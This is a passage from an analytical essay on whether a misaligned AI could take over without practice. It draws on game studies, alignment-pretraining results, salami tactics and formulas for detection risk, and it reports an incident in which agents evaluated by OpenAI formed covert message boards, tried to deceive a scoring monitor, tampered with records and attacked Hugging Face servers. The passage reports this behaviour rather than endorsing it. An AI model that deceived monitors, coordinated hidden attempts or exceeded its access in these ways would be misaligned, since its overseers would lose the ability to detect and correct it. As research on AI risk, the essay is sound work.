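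Nobody has done that kind of work on AI takeover, and an AI could not openly ask for it. The AI might write its own advice after simulating parts of a plan, but it could not replay a real takeover attempt as the researchers could replay games of Diplomacy.

The models made and broke promises without being told to deceive. Duffy and colleagues had another AI model identify the promises that four models made and check whether they kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% to 51%. These figures overstate deliberate betrayal, because the researchers also counted promises that a model failed to act on. In a separate test, a model playing Turkey tried to win over players who all regarded it as an enemy. Lies worked 11% of the time, and appeals to reason, fairness or empathy worked less often. But every target was a copy of the same small model, so the result is weak evidence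 about deceiving people.

The opponents in all these games were language models, most of them weak. Duffy and colleagues included no human players, so we can't tell from the scores how a model that has only read about the game compares with a person who has played for years. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, a program built for Diplomacy, reached human level against human players, but only after extensive training on human games and with a separate system for planning moves. If general models need the same to play well against people, reading has not replaced practice even in a board game with published rules.

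### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a researcher at King's College London, tested models in a setting closer to statecraft. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, each in a different scenario, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

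On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly stated its intent, and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the statement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the affected side knew.

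The models clearly started with a lot of strategic knowledge. They announced peaceful intentions while preparing attacks, reasoned about what the opponent believed, and built reputations. Payne found behaviour that fits well-known theories of deterrence and escalation, which isn't surprising, since the models' training data presumably included those theories and many commentaries on them.

Claude Sonnet 4 won 67% of its games against the other models. It won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. These figures are rough because each comes from only a handful of games. Each model had the same knowledge in both conditions, so whether it could use that knowledge to win apparently depended on the deadline. Someone who assessed either model only on games without a deadline would have misjudged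 how it performs with one.

None of the models gave way or withdrew in any game, even when losing badly. At most they reduced the level of violence. Threats more often provoked the other side to escalate than to comply. History has many leaders who backed down and survived, most famously Khrushchev, who withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. The models had surely read about him, but they did not follow such examples. In earlier research that Payne cites, language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China were also more aggressive than national security experts, and could not adjust properly to different kinds of opponent.

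Some of this may come from the game, which required a winner and may have led the models to play to win. The models may also have known that no real government was at risk. The tests can't show whether a winning strategy would work on people, because the opponents were always other models. Newer models have since surpassed the ones in both studies and may handle these games much better, as they did with the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to repeated tests than to these scores.

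Together, the Diplomacy and crisis games suggest that reading gives a model a good grasp of what kinds of move exist and what theorists say about them, but much less reliable judgement about which move to make against a particular opponent. This is a reason to expect a first takeover attempt to be worse than the attacker's general knowledge would suggest, but not to expect a beginner's attempt.

### Stories about AI

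Training text also contains many stories in which an AI tries to seize power, but they are close to worthless as evidence of what would work. An author needs a conflict long enough to fill a book, and usually a way for the heroes to fight back. A story in which the AI failed at once or won quietly near the start would be dull. The success rate of fictional AIs therefore reflects what readers enjoy. Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and others, 2025), aim for accuracy, but they still depend on guesses about events that nobody has observed.

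Stories may still affect what a model is inclined to do. If most text about AI systems describes them as scheming, a model playing the part of an AI assistant may scheme too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers further trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude, the company's AI model, often cheats on its tasks to get a higher score. The documents contained no examples of how to cheat, but the models became somewhat more inclined to do so. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the worst of the behaviour.

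Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea from the start of training. They trained four versions of a fairly small model on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, changing only what the text said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with text about evil machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the other two, they used ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems facing difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

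The researchers then asked each model what an AI would do in thousands of situations, giving it one acceptable and one misaligned answer to choose from. They left one group of situations out of the invented documents to see whether any effect would spread beyond the ones the documents covered.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned answers, questions that the documents covered | Misaligned answers, questions that they did not cover |
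|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra text about misbehaving AI had a small effect on the questions the documents covered and none on the others. Text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect on both. After the usual chatbot training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. They also report that the harmful effect lasted when such text was added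 in some other ways.

The experiment can't separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI, because the filter removed about 9% of the training text, including journalism and AI safety research as well as science fiction. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from deciding to act, particularly for a model too small to carry out any of the plans described.

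These studies help forecasters estimate the chance that an AI would attempt a takeover, but hardly help them estimate the chance that it would succeed. They might bear on success indirectly if an AI that behaved like the ones in stories also copied their timing and made a dramatic move long before it could win. Its first attempt would then be more likely to fail, but Tice and colleagues measured only which answers their models chose, not how well any model would plan.

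## Whether small, reversible steps can replace practice

Reading can teach an AI how institutions usually behave, but it is a poor guide to what particular people will do. An AI could find that out by taking a small action and watching how they respond. The best reply to the no-practice argument may be that, although an AI cannot attempt a takeover repeatedly, it does not have to attempt the whole takeover at once. A misaligned AI could gain a little influence, see what happened and correct its mistakes before trying to gain more, using each step as practice for the next.

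### What this kind of learning requires

Learning by small steps works only under certain conditions:

- A step that goes wrong can be undone, or at least doesn't rule out another.
- The AI finds out fairly soon whether the step worked, and why.
- The AI keeps what it has gained while it prepares the next step.
- People don't notice the step, or they take it for something harmless.

Ordinary work often meets all of these conditions, but they conflict when the aim is to gain influence against people's wishes. An AI learns how people react to a step only if they notice it, so the steps least likely to be noticed teach it the least about those people. A lack of reaction is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that nobody noticed the step or that somebody did and has started keeping a record.

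People tolerate many small steps by an AI because they can undo them, but influence that people can take back at any time is of little use for seizing power. Suppose a company lets an AI agent approve small payments. At first, the company can withdraw that permission in a minute. The agent becomes hard to remove only when the staff who used to approve the payments have left and nobody remembers how they did it.

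### Salami tactics

In the late 1940s, the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon more and more of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, when both superpowers eroded each other's sphere of influence by steps that began "too small to provoke a reaction". In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that many territories are not worth a war. A threat of war is therefore a weak defence against someone who takes a little at a time.

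The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe an imaginary Soviet seizure of West Berlin in small steps. The Soviets blame the West for some border clashes, send a division to keep things calm, close the route to the city in the name of sovereignty, and then offer to supply it. No single act is clearly an invasion, but by the end they hold the city.

Something like the third of those acts happened in 1948, when the Soviets blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The Western powers supplied the city by air until the Soviets lifted the blockade the following May. The Soviets lost fairly little by trying and found out how far their opponents would go. A state can take this kind of risk because its opponents can't switch it off, but an AI whose developer caught it doing the equivalent might not get another try.

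Maass modelled a state's decision to use salami tactics and identified five conditions that make them more attractive, including retaliation that would badly hurt the side retaliating, a low chance that the other side will reverse the gain, and some way to calm fears about what the state will take next. Today, a developer can usually retaliate against an AI system with little harm to itself, since it can withdraw a model or restrict its permissions without risking a war. Retaliation would do more harm as more people came to depend on the system.

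### Elected leaders who remove checks on their power

Elected leaders who dismantle their own democracies provide more cases. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that open-ended coups and blatant fraud on election day had declined since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement" had increased. This is when an elected leader weakens, one by one, the institutions that limit his power, often by legal means. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, drew on sixteen cases to argue that the slow pace itself helps the leader, because a series of small abuses divides and disorients the opposition.

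Leaders who tried to dismantle democracy gradually were presumably beginners, like most coup leaders. Some succeeded by going slowly, but many failed. *Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where democracy survived with similar countries where it broke down. Where democracy survived, the leaders had made serious errors, such as major policy blunders, that eventually cost them their positions. Where it broke down, the leaders had mostly avoided such errors or limited the damage. Going slowly gave leaders time to correct mistakes, but some mistakes still ended their attempts.

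In *Prof. Corrales*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, the political scientist Javier Corrales argues that voters can still remove a leader who has been eroding democracy for years, because even heavily manipulated elections can remain competitive. Bermeo also judged the newer forms of backsliding easier to reverse than the older ones.

Elected leaders also begin with advantages that an AI lacks. They hold office legally and have a party whose members benefit if they stay. Haggard and Kaufman also list control of the legislature among the main causes of backsliding. An AI begins with whatever access people have given it. These cases show that gradual methods can work for someone who already has a lot of power, but they are less informative about how to get that power.

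### Losing control without a takeover attempt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI planning to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

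Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. They compare one that depends on taxes from AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from something like oil and needs its citizens less. Obvious remedies may only move the problem. For example, if the state shared out the wealth AI created, people would have an income again, but the state would have more power over them.

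In this scenario, nobody needs a rehearsal because everyone learns by trial and error. A firm lets an AI system choose suppliers, checks the results and extends the arrangement if it saves money. The AI system has nothing to hide, because the firm wants it to do this. Each firm could reverse its own decision, but a firm that went back to human staff might lose customers to competitors that didn't, so it would be much harder for all of them to reverse together.

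*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it. Such a loss of control still affects the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, because a misaligned AI would be making its attempt when much of the economy already depended on AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms but do not measure them. They propose statistics that would show whether the process is under way, such as the share of GDP produced by AI and the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and similar ones for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is reasonable, since a society that had stopped working properly for people might have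 trouble keeping its universities, power grids and chip factories running.

### How small risks of discovery add up

If an AI does mean to seize control, every step carries some risk that people find out. If the risk is *d* at each of *n* steps and the steps are independent, the chain formula gives the chance that nobody finds out:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If an AI has a 5% risk of being noticed at each step, it has about a 21% chance of getting through 30 steps unnoticed. At 1%, it has about a 74% chance. The answer therefore depends on the risk per step, which nobody knows. A forecaster should calculate the chance of success for each plausible risk and average those chances, weighted by how likely each risk is, rather than use the average risk. For example, if the risk per step is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the chance of getting through is about 52%, although the average risk is still 5%.

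Making the steps smaller helps only if it reduces the risk by enough. Suppose an AI could reach some position in 10 steps with a 10% risk each, or in 20 steps of half the size:

| Risk at each half-size step | Chance of getting through 10 full-size steps | Chance of getting through 20 half-size steps |
|---|---|---|
| Still 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 35% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 35% | 60% |

Salami tactics depend on people ignoring anything below a certain size. A random audit, by contrast, is as likely to pick out a small action as a large one. Someone assessing a developer's safeguards can therefore ask whether they work more like a size threshold or a random audit.

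The formula assumes that a step can no longer be discovered once the AI has finished it. But computer systems keep records, and someone may look at an old one years later. Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of discovery when the AI takes it, and the same chance during every later step. If steps could be discovered only when taken, the AI would complete 30 steps undiscovered 86% of the time. With the risk from old records included, it would do so about 10% of the time.

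The AI might improve its chances by learning what people notice. If the risk started at 5% and fell by a tenth with each step, the AI would have about a 62% chance of getting through 30 steps. People might also mistake a step they notice for an ordinary malfunction, in which case the AI would lose the step but could try again. So *d* should be the risk that people notice a step and understand what it is, which is lower than the risk that they notice it.

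### Whether the last step is like the others

Small steps teach an AI how people behave when they don't know they have an opponent. An AI might learn from a thousand ordinary requests what its colleagues will agree to, and still know very little about how they would respond if they thought it was trying to overpower them. Small steps can't fail in the same way as a takeover attempt, because the response most dangerous to the attempt comes only after people understand what is happening.

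Later steps may also be riskier than early ones, since they have to achieve more. If the risk started at 1% and rose by a tenth of its previous value with each step, it would reach about 16% at the thirtieth, and the chance of getting through all 30 would be about 18%. The AI would get through the first ten steps about 85% of the time, so it would be badly overconfident if it judged its prospects by those steps.

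One reply is that there may be no last step. If each gain also reduced people's ability to resist, they might not realise what had happened until it was too late to stop it, as in the imaginary seizure of West Berlin. This is possible, but only if people miss or tolerate every step up to that point, including the largest. The no-practice argument therefore still applies to the part of a takeover that people would resist, and small steps would help the AI most by making that part smaller.

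### Whether minor roles filter out bad systems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that organisations don't give important decisions to systems that haven't proved reliable in less important ones. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more responsibility. So an AI couldn't use minor roles to practise misbehaving, because it would lose the chance to be promoted.

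Researchers disagree about how strictly companies would apply such a filter. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, because they think poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the industry and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But they concede that social media went differently, because it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. A filter based on past failures works best when people can tell who or what failed. When influence grows in small steps, that may be hard to tell, as it is with social media.

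The filter also has trouble with an AI that behaves well until it gets a major role. Suppose 10 of every 100 systems are misaligned. If trials in minor roles reject 80% of those and wrongly reject 5% of the others, 2 misaligned systems and about 86 good ones pass, so roughly 2% of the systems that get major roles are misaligned. But if the misaligned systems behave well in the trials to get promoted, they are rejected no more often than the others, and their share stays at 10%.

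Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility deceptive alignment and note that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use AI to help detect deception, and safeguards such as financial controls would remain even if a deceptive model got through. In the example above, a method that caught half of the patient systems would reduce their share of major roles to about 5%. So the answer depends on how well developers can detect a motive that a system has never acted on, and good behaviour in minor roles provides little information about such a motive.

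An AI that waits also gives up most of the practice. It can learn how an organisation works and what its staff expect, and it can gain their trust, but it doesn't find out what happens when it acts against them. An AI that tests its limits does find out, but it runs the risks of discovery described above. Someone who worries about both kinds of AI can't assume that a single AI has both years of practice at misbehaving and a clean record, unless she also assumes that it was never caught.

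### Do AI systems learn on the job?

Learning by small steps also requires an AI to improve from its own experience. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the restocking.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic's employees a discount, even though they were almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.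 Anthropic concluded that Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase, when weeks with a loss largely disappeared. By then Anthropic had moved the shop to newer models, given the agent customer-tracking software, and let it always see what it had paid for an item. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, acting as chief executive, reduced discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and Anthropic thought it had many of the same blind spots because it ran on the same model. The agents were still easy to fool. They were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

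The shop improved mainly because people studied what had gone wrong and changed the models, tools and instructions. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so some of the improvement had nothing to do with the agent. Nobody would knowingly give this kind of help to an AI that was trying to overpower them, but people might do so without realizing it, since better tools and checking habits are useful for almost anything.

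*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. One is Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge. Luna ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026), and the shop had brought in only $2,000 when reporters wrote about it (Retail Owners Institute, *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*). Backlund, one of the people behind the shop, said Luna could do each task individually but might lack "something more strategic".

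Memory is part of the difficulty, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent can carry a lesson forward only as text. The agent must either fit that text in its context window (the amount a model can take in at once) or save it as notes to look up later. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted. Notes can store a fact such as a supplier's price, but they store skills poorly, and the agent has to remember to consult them.

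Agents can now work for much longer periods. In a newer test from Andon Labs, listed in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, processing many millions of tokens and dealing with some suppliers who work against it. Each model's score is an average over five runs, which measures how well the model handles one long task but not whether an agent would do better in its second year of running the business. Learning by small steps depends on that kind of improvement, and public tests of it were scarce in 2026.

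Developers can also train a new model on records of what an earlier one did, so lessons may outlast the agent that learned them. But the new model may not share the old one's goals. Claudius ran on three successive models in less than a year, and a misaligned AI gaining influence slowly would have to preserve its gains through such replacements. Copies of a model running at the same time can share what they learn, which makes it harder to say how many attempts an AI gets.

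An AI that wanted to keep its gains would also need a foothold that people could not easily remove. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

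## Counting attempts when many copies can try

According to premise 2, an AI cannot try a takeover repeatedly, because it gets no more attempts once people notice a failure. This is most plausible for a single AI, but a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time. In one hacking evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If every copy could make an attempt, a small chance of success per attempt might add up to a large one. The overall chance depends on how many failures people recognise and how alike the copies are.

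### How the attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt has a chance *s* of success, that the attempts are independent, and that nobody notices the failures. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With *s* at 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Now suppose that people sometimes do notice. Each attempt has a chance *d* of ending in a recognised failure, which people notice and identify as what it was, and the first one ends the series. An attempt that fails without anyone recognising it changes nothing, so the AI goes on to the next. Only a success or a recognised failure can settle the matter, and the chance that a success comes first is

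*s* / (*s* + *d*)

With *s* at 1% and *d* at 10%, the AI's chance of success is about 9%. Adding copies doesn't raise it, because the series lasts only about nine attempts on average. If the AI hid its failures well enough to cut *d* to 2%, its chance would rise to 33%. A forecaster who accepts premise 2 therefore needs the ratio of *s* to *d* and can mostly ignore the number of copies.

The second formula assumes that attempts come one at a time and that people stop the rest immediately. In practice they need time to respond, and many copies might start before they do. If *m* attempts start together, and one success is enough even if people catch some of the others, the AI's chance is

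(1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ) / (1 − (1 − *s* − *d*)ᵐ)

| Attempts that start before people can respond | Chance that one succeeds (*s* = 1%, *d* = 10%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 27% |
| 100 | 63% |

These figures likely overstate the AI's chances. A takeover attempt would probably take a long time, so an alarm about one copy would put people on guard against others that were still trying.

A recognised failure may also not stop further attempts, since one developer might withdraw its model while others kept running theirs. If it takes *k* recognised failures to stop every attempt, the AIs' chance of success becomes 1 − (*d* / (*s* + *d*))ᵏ. If five developers ignored one another's incidents, a 9% chance would become 38%.

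The odds may also change between attempts. If the AI learned enough from each unrecognised failure to multiply its chance of success by 1.1, starting from 1%, it would succeed before a recognised failure about 18% of the time. But people learn too, and better defences would lower *s* and raise *d*.

### Copies share blind spots

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not, because the copies have identical weights. The copies behave differently because they get different instructions and because a model normally picks each word partly at random. Running a model a hundred times is like asking one person the same question on a hundred different days. The answers will vary, but a fact the person never learned will be missing from all of them.

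METR's repeated runs show the effect. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, so six tries at those were no better than one.

The same average chance per attempt can therefore lead to very different results over many attempts:

| How an average of 1% per attempt might arise | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt independently has a 1% chance | 10% | 63% |
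| A 10% chance that the model can do it at all, in which case each attempt has a 10% chance | 7% | 10% |
| A 1% chance that the model can do it at all, in which case every attempt works | 1% | 1% |

In the middle case, 100 copies have only about the same chance of success as ten independent attempts. However many copies try, their combined chance can't exceed the chance that the model is able to succeed at all. Recognised failures lower the combined chance further. If each failure has a 10% chance (*d*) of being recognised, and recognition ends the series, the AI has a 5% chance of success in the middle case, compared with 9% for independent attempts.

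Copies needn't be quite this similar. An AI could give them different plans, and copies with different tools or information would make different mistakes. Models from different companies should differ more, although the companies train them on much of the same text. A new version may lack the old one's blind spot, so a hundred failures by one model are weak evidence about its successor.

### What counts as one attempt

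Before counting attempts, a forecaster has to decide which AIs count as the same agent. Carlsmith treats copies as a single agent if they work towards the same results in the world and share a history. This includes copies with the same weights and goals, later versions that keep those goals, and new systems that older ones train to share them. It excludes models from different companies that happen to have similar goals, and copies whose goals concern only their own individual fates.

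On this definition, his four forms of decisive strategic advantage imply different numbers of attempts:

| Form | When humans would lose control | What the attempts look like |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from any other | One agent's effort, perhaps through many copies |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to work together all choose to try | One joint effort |
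| Short-term correlation | A set of agents all seek power in harmful ways within a short period, without coordinating | Many efforts close together |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | Many efforts spread over months or years |

Premise 2 fits the unilateral form best. The agent may have thousands of copies, but if one is caught, the others are exposed too. A cautious agent would therefore hold most of them back, and might make far fewer attempts than it has copies.

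In the coordination form, the agents also have to recruit one another, and any recruit might report the plan. If 700 agents each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, they would keep the secret only 3% of the time. But copies of one model are likely to make the same choice, so if one wouldn't report, the others probably wouldn't either. This similarity makes a secret joint attempt easier, though it also makes repeated attempts less valuable to an AI. Carlsmith suggests denying AI systems the channels they would need to coordinate, but he expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

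Even if agents could not communicate, their attempts could still be correlated over short periods. A war or natural disaster might make seizing power look more promising to many agents at once. One agent's visible attempt might also prompt others to act, because they hoped to share in its success or feared that its capture would make their own position worse. A recognised failure could then set off new attempts, whereas premise 2 predicts that it would end the series. Agents that joined in might be badly prepared, because they would not have chosen the timing.

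With long-term correlation, people have time to deal with each agent before the next one acts, and Carlsmith thinks this form is easier to avoid than short-term correlation. The outcome depends on whether people undo the agents' gains faster than new ones appear. The average number of gains in place equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each lasts. If agents made two gains a month and people took six months to undo each, about twelve would be in place at any time. If people took two weeks, about one would be. Humans could lose control this way without any single attempt succeeding, so it is little reassurance that a first attempt would probably fail.

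### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Evidence about how large numbers of copies behave together comes from the July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs events from the records of about 1,300 agents and the messages they sent one another.

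The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate of 30–40%. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some of those with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for others. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took full control of one.

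The agents were trying to get a passing score, not to take over. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the full report, says they had a universal way to cheat the test within four hours. But they believed the scoring system would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the simple cheat would have worked.

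The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in learning about the scoring system or getting access to it. About two thirds also showed interest in obtaining shared resources or login details, which would be useful for many purposes. An AI model classified the agents, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its classifications carefully.

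### A shared mistake and shared ideas

The false belief about scoring looks like a shared blind spot. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards. But the similarity of the copies can't fully explain the belief, which came from a published description of the test that agents had read and also spread through the message board. At least one agent seems to have decided as its run was ending that the simple cheat was good enough, but the larger effort continued.

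The copies also had the same useful ideas. Agents had set up another message board five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. At least two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Agents also understood messages that should have been too terse to make much sense to a stranger. Wijk and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the agents being similar models working on similar tasks. Copies like these need less preparation to work together than strangers would.

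Shared blind spots affected the investigation too. Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although instances of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. The analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. A second suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the action. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the analysing agents lying, but were not confident they would have caught one. If a developer uses copies of a model to watch that model, *d* may be lowest for the failures that the model treats as normal.

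### How findings spread

Before the attack spread, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part. Then one agent found a method that worked, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds switched to the attack within hours. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some time, over 90% quickly joined. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the situation Carlsmith describes, in which one agent's visible move changes what the others do, though these agents could also talk to one another.

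Agents also passed on knowledge. The agent that founded the main board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

Agents running out of time also volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results. In one case an agent tried something risky and never reported back, and others warned everyone not to repeat it. The group could keep trying even though that agent had only one attempt. This is perhaps the incident's strongest evidence against premise 2, because a human conspirator who fails badly can rarely be replaced by someone with the same abilities and a copy of his notes.

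Mistakes also spread through the board. One agent predicted when a wave of disruptions to the agents' runs would arrive and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the wave came much later. Other agents sometimes corrected such errors, and they had quickly disproved an earlier prediction of the same kind. Wijk and colleagues also caution that the AI models they used for analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

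No agent on the board told a human. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six considered it, but found none that tried. A few agents had scruples. One refused to join the attack, and another blocked a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation. But the earlier calculation shows that if each agent had even a small independent chance of reporting, a group of this size would have been exposed. That none reported suggests the copies' choices were closely linked.

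### Whether a failure ended the series

An earlier round of messaging had ended by accident on 4 July, when the agents' heavy traffic crashed the internal system they were using to communicate. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had gained administrator access to the system, and replaced it, which erased the messages. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the staff who dealt with the incident did not realise that agents had been using the system as a secret message network. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and agents were messaging one another again within a day.

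People had noticed a failure and repaired the damage, but they had not identified everything that was going on. In the second formula, the messaging counts as an unrecognised failure even though it set off a security investigation. Erasing the messages also may not have removed the habit. According to the podcast, talking to other agents and using the internet helped a model score higher in training. If so, the habit could have been in the weights.

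Most of the agents in the attack, including all of the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. At least one of them apparently mistook the lockout for a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. It had not learned to recognise an opponent's response from thousands of attempts at computer problems.

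### Repeated attempts at a part

The agents made many attempts at parts of their plan. For example, they repeatedly tried to get information out of the scoring system, and after many failures one of them learned how part of it worked. But as far as Wijk and colleagues could see, the agents had not achieved their overall aim of getting past the imagined check by 13 July. They might have succeeded if they had run for longer.

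Repeated attempts can make a plan far more likely to work, but any step that allows only one attempt limits how much they help. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has about a one-in-a-million chance of working if each step allows a single attempt. With ten independent attempts at every step, the chance rises to 98%. But if one step allows only a single attempt and has a 10% chance of success, the whole plan can't do better than 10%, however often the AI repeats the others.

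Retrying also risks detection. Suppose the AI can repeat 19 of the steps as often as it likes, but people recognise 5% of the failures and then stop any further attempts. Each of those steps has an *s* of 50% and a *d* of 2.5%, so the AI has a 95% chance of getting past it. The AI gets through all 19 about 40% of the time, and the last step brings its overall chance down to 4%.

An AI attempting a takeover would get only one try at the step that people resisted. A hundred copies couldn't each test that resistance, because people would be on guard after the first attempt. So having many copies is good evidence that an AI would solve the parts of a takeover that resemble ordinary technical problems, but much weaker evidence that it would succeed at the part that depends on how people react.

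Reports of misbehaviour mostly count attempts at parts of a takeover. In one set of cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 15%. If the rate were 8% and the runs were independent, 50 more runs would almost certainly include at least one such action. Developers run agents far more often than that, so they should expect unsanctioned actions to be common. But an unsanctioned action in a test is not an attempt at takeover, so 8% is the wrong number to use in the formulas for *s* or for the chance of an attempt.

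### "More than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, published her personal view of the incident on 28 August 2026. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and perhaps left notes for one another. She was surprised by the scale of the cooperation, the agents' willingness to make sacrifices for one another, and their efforts to falsify their own records. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, which usually involved a single agent tampering with a test, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

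Cotra's line compares the incident with earlier ones on how many agents were involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals were, and how much they deceived. These measures are mostly about what agents are inclined to do, so they bear more on whether an AI would attempt a takeover than on whether it would succeed. The line is not a probability of takeover. As with any plan that has one hard step, an AI could be more than halfway along by these measures and still have very little chance of finishing.

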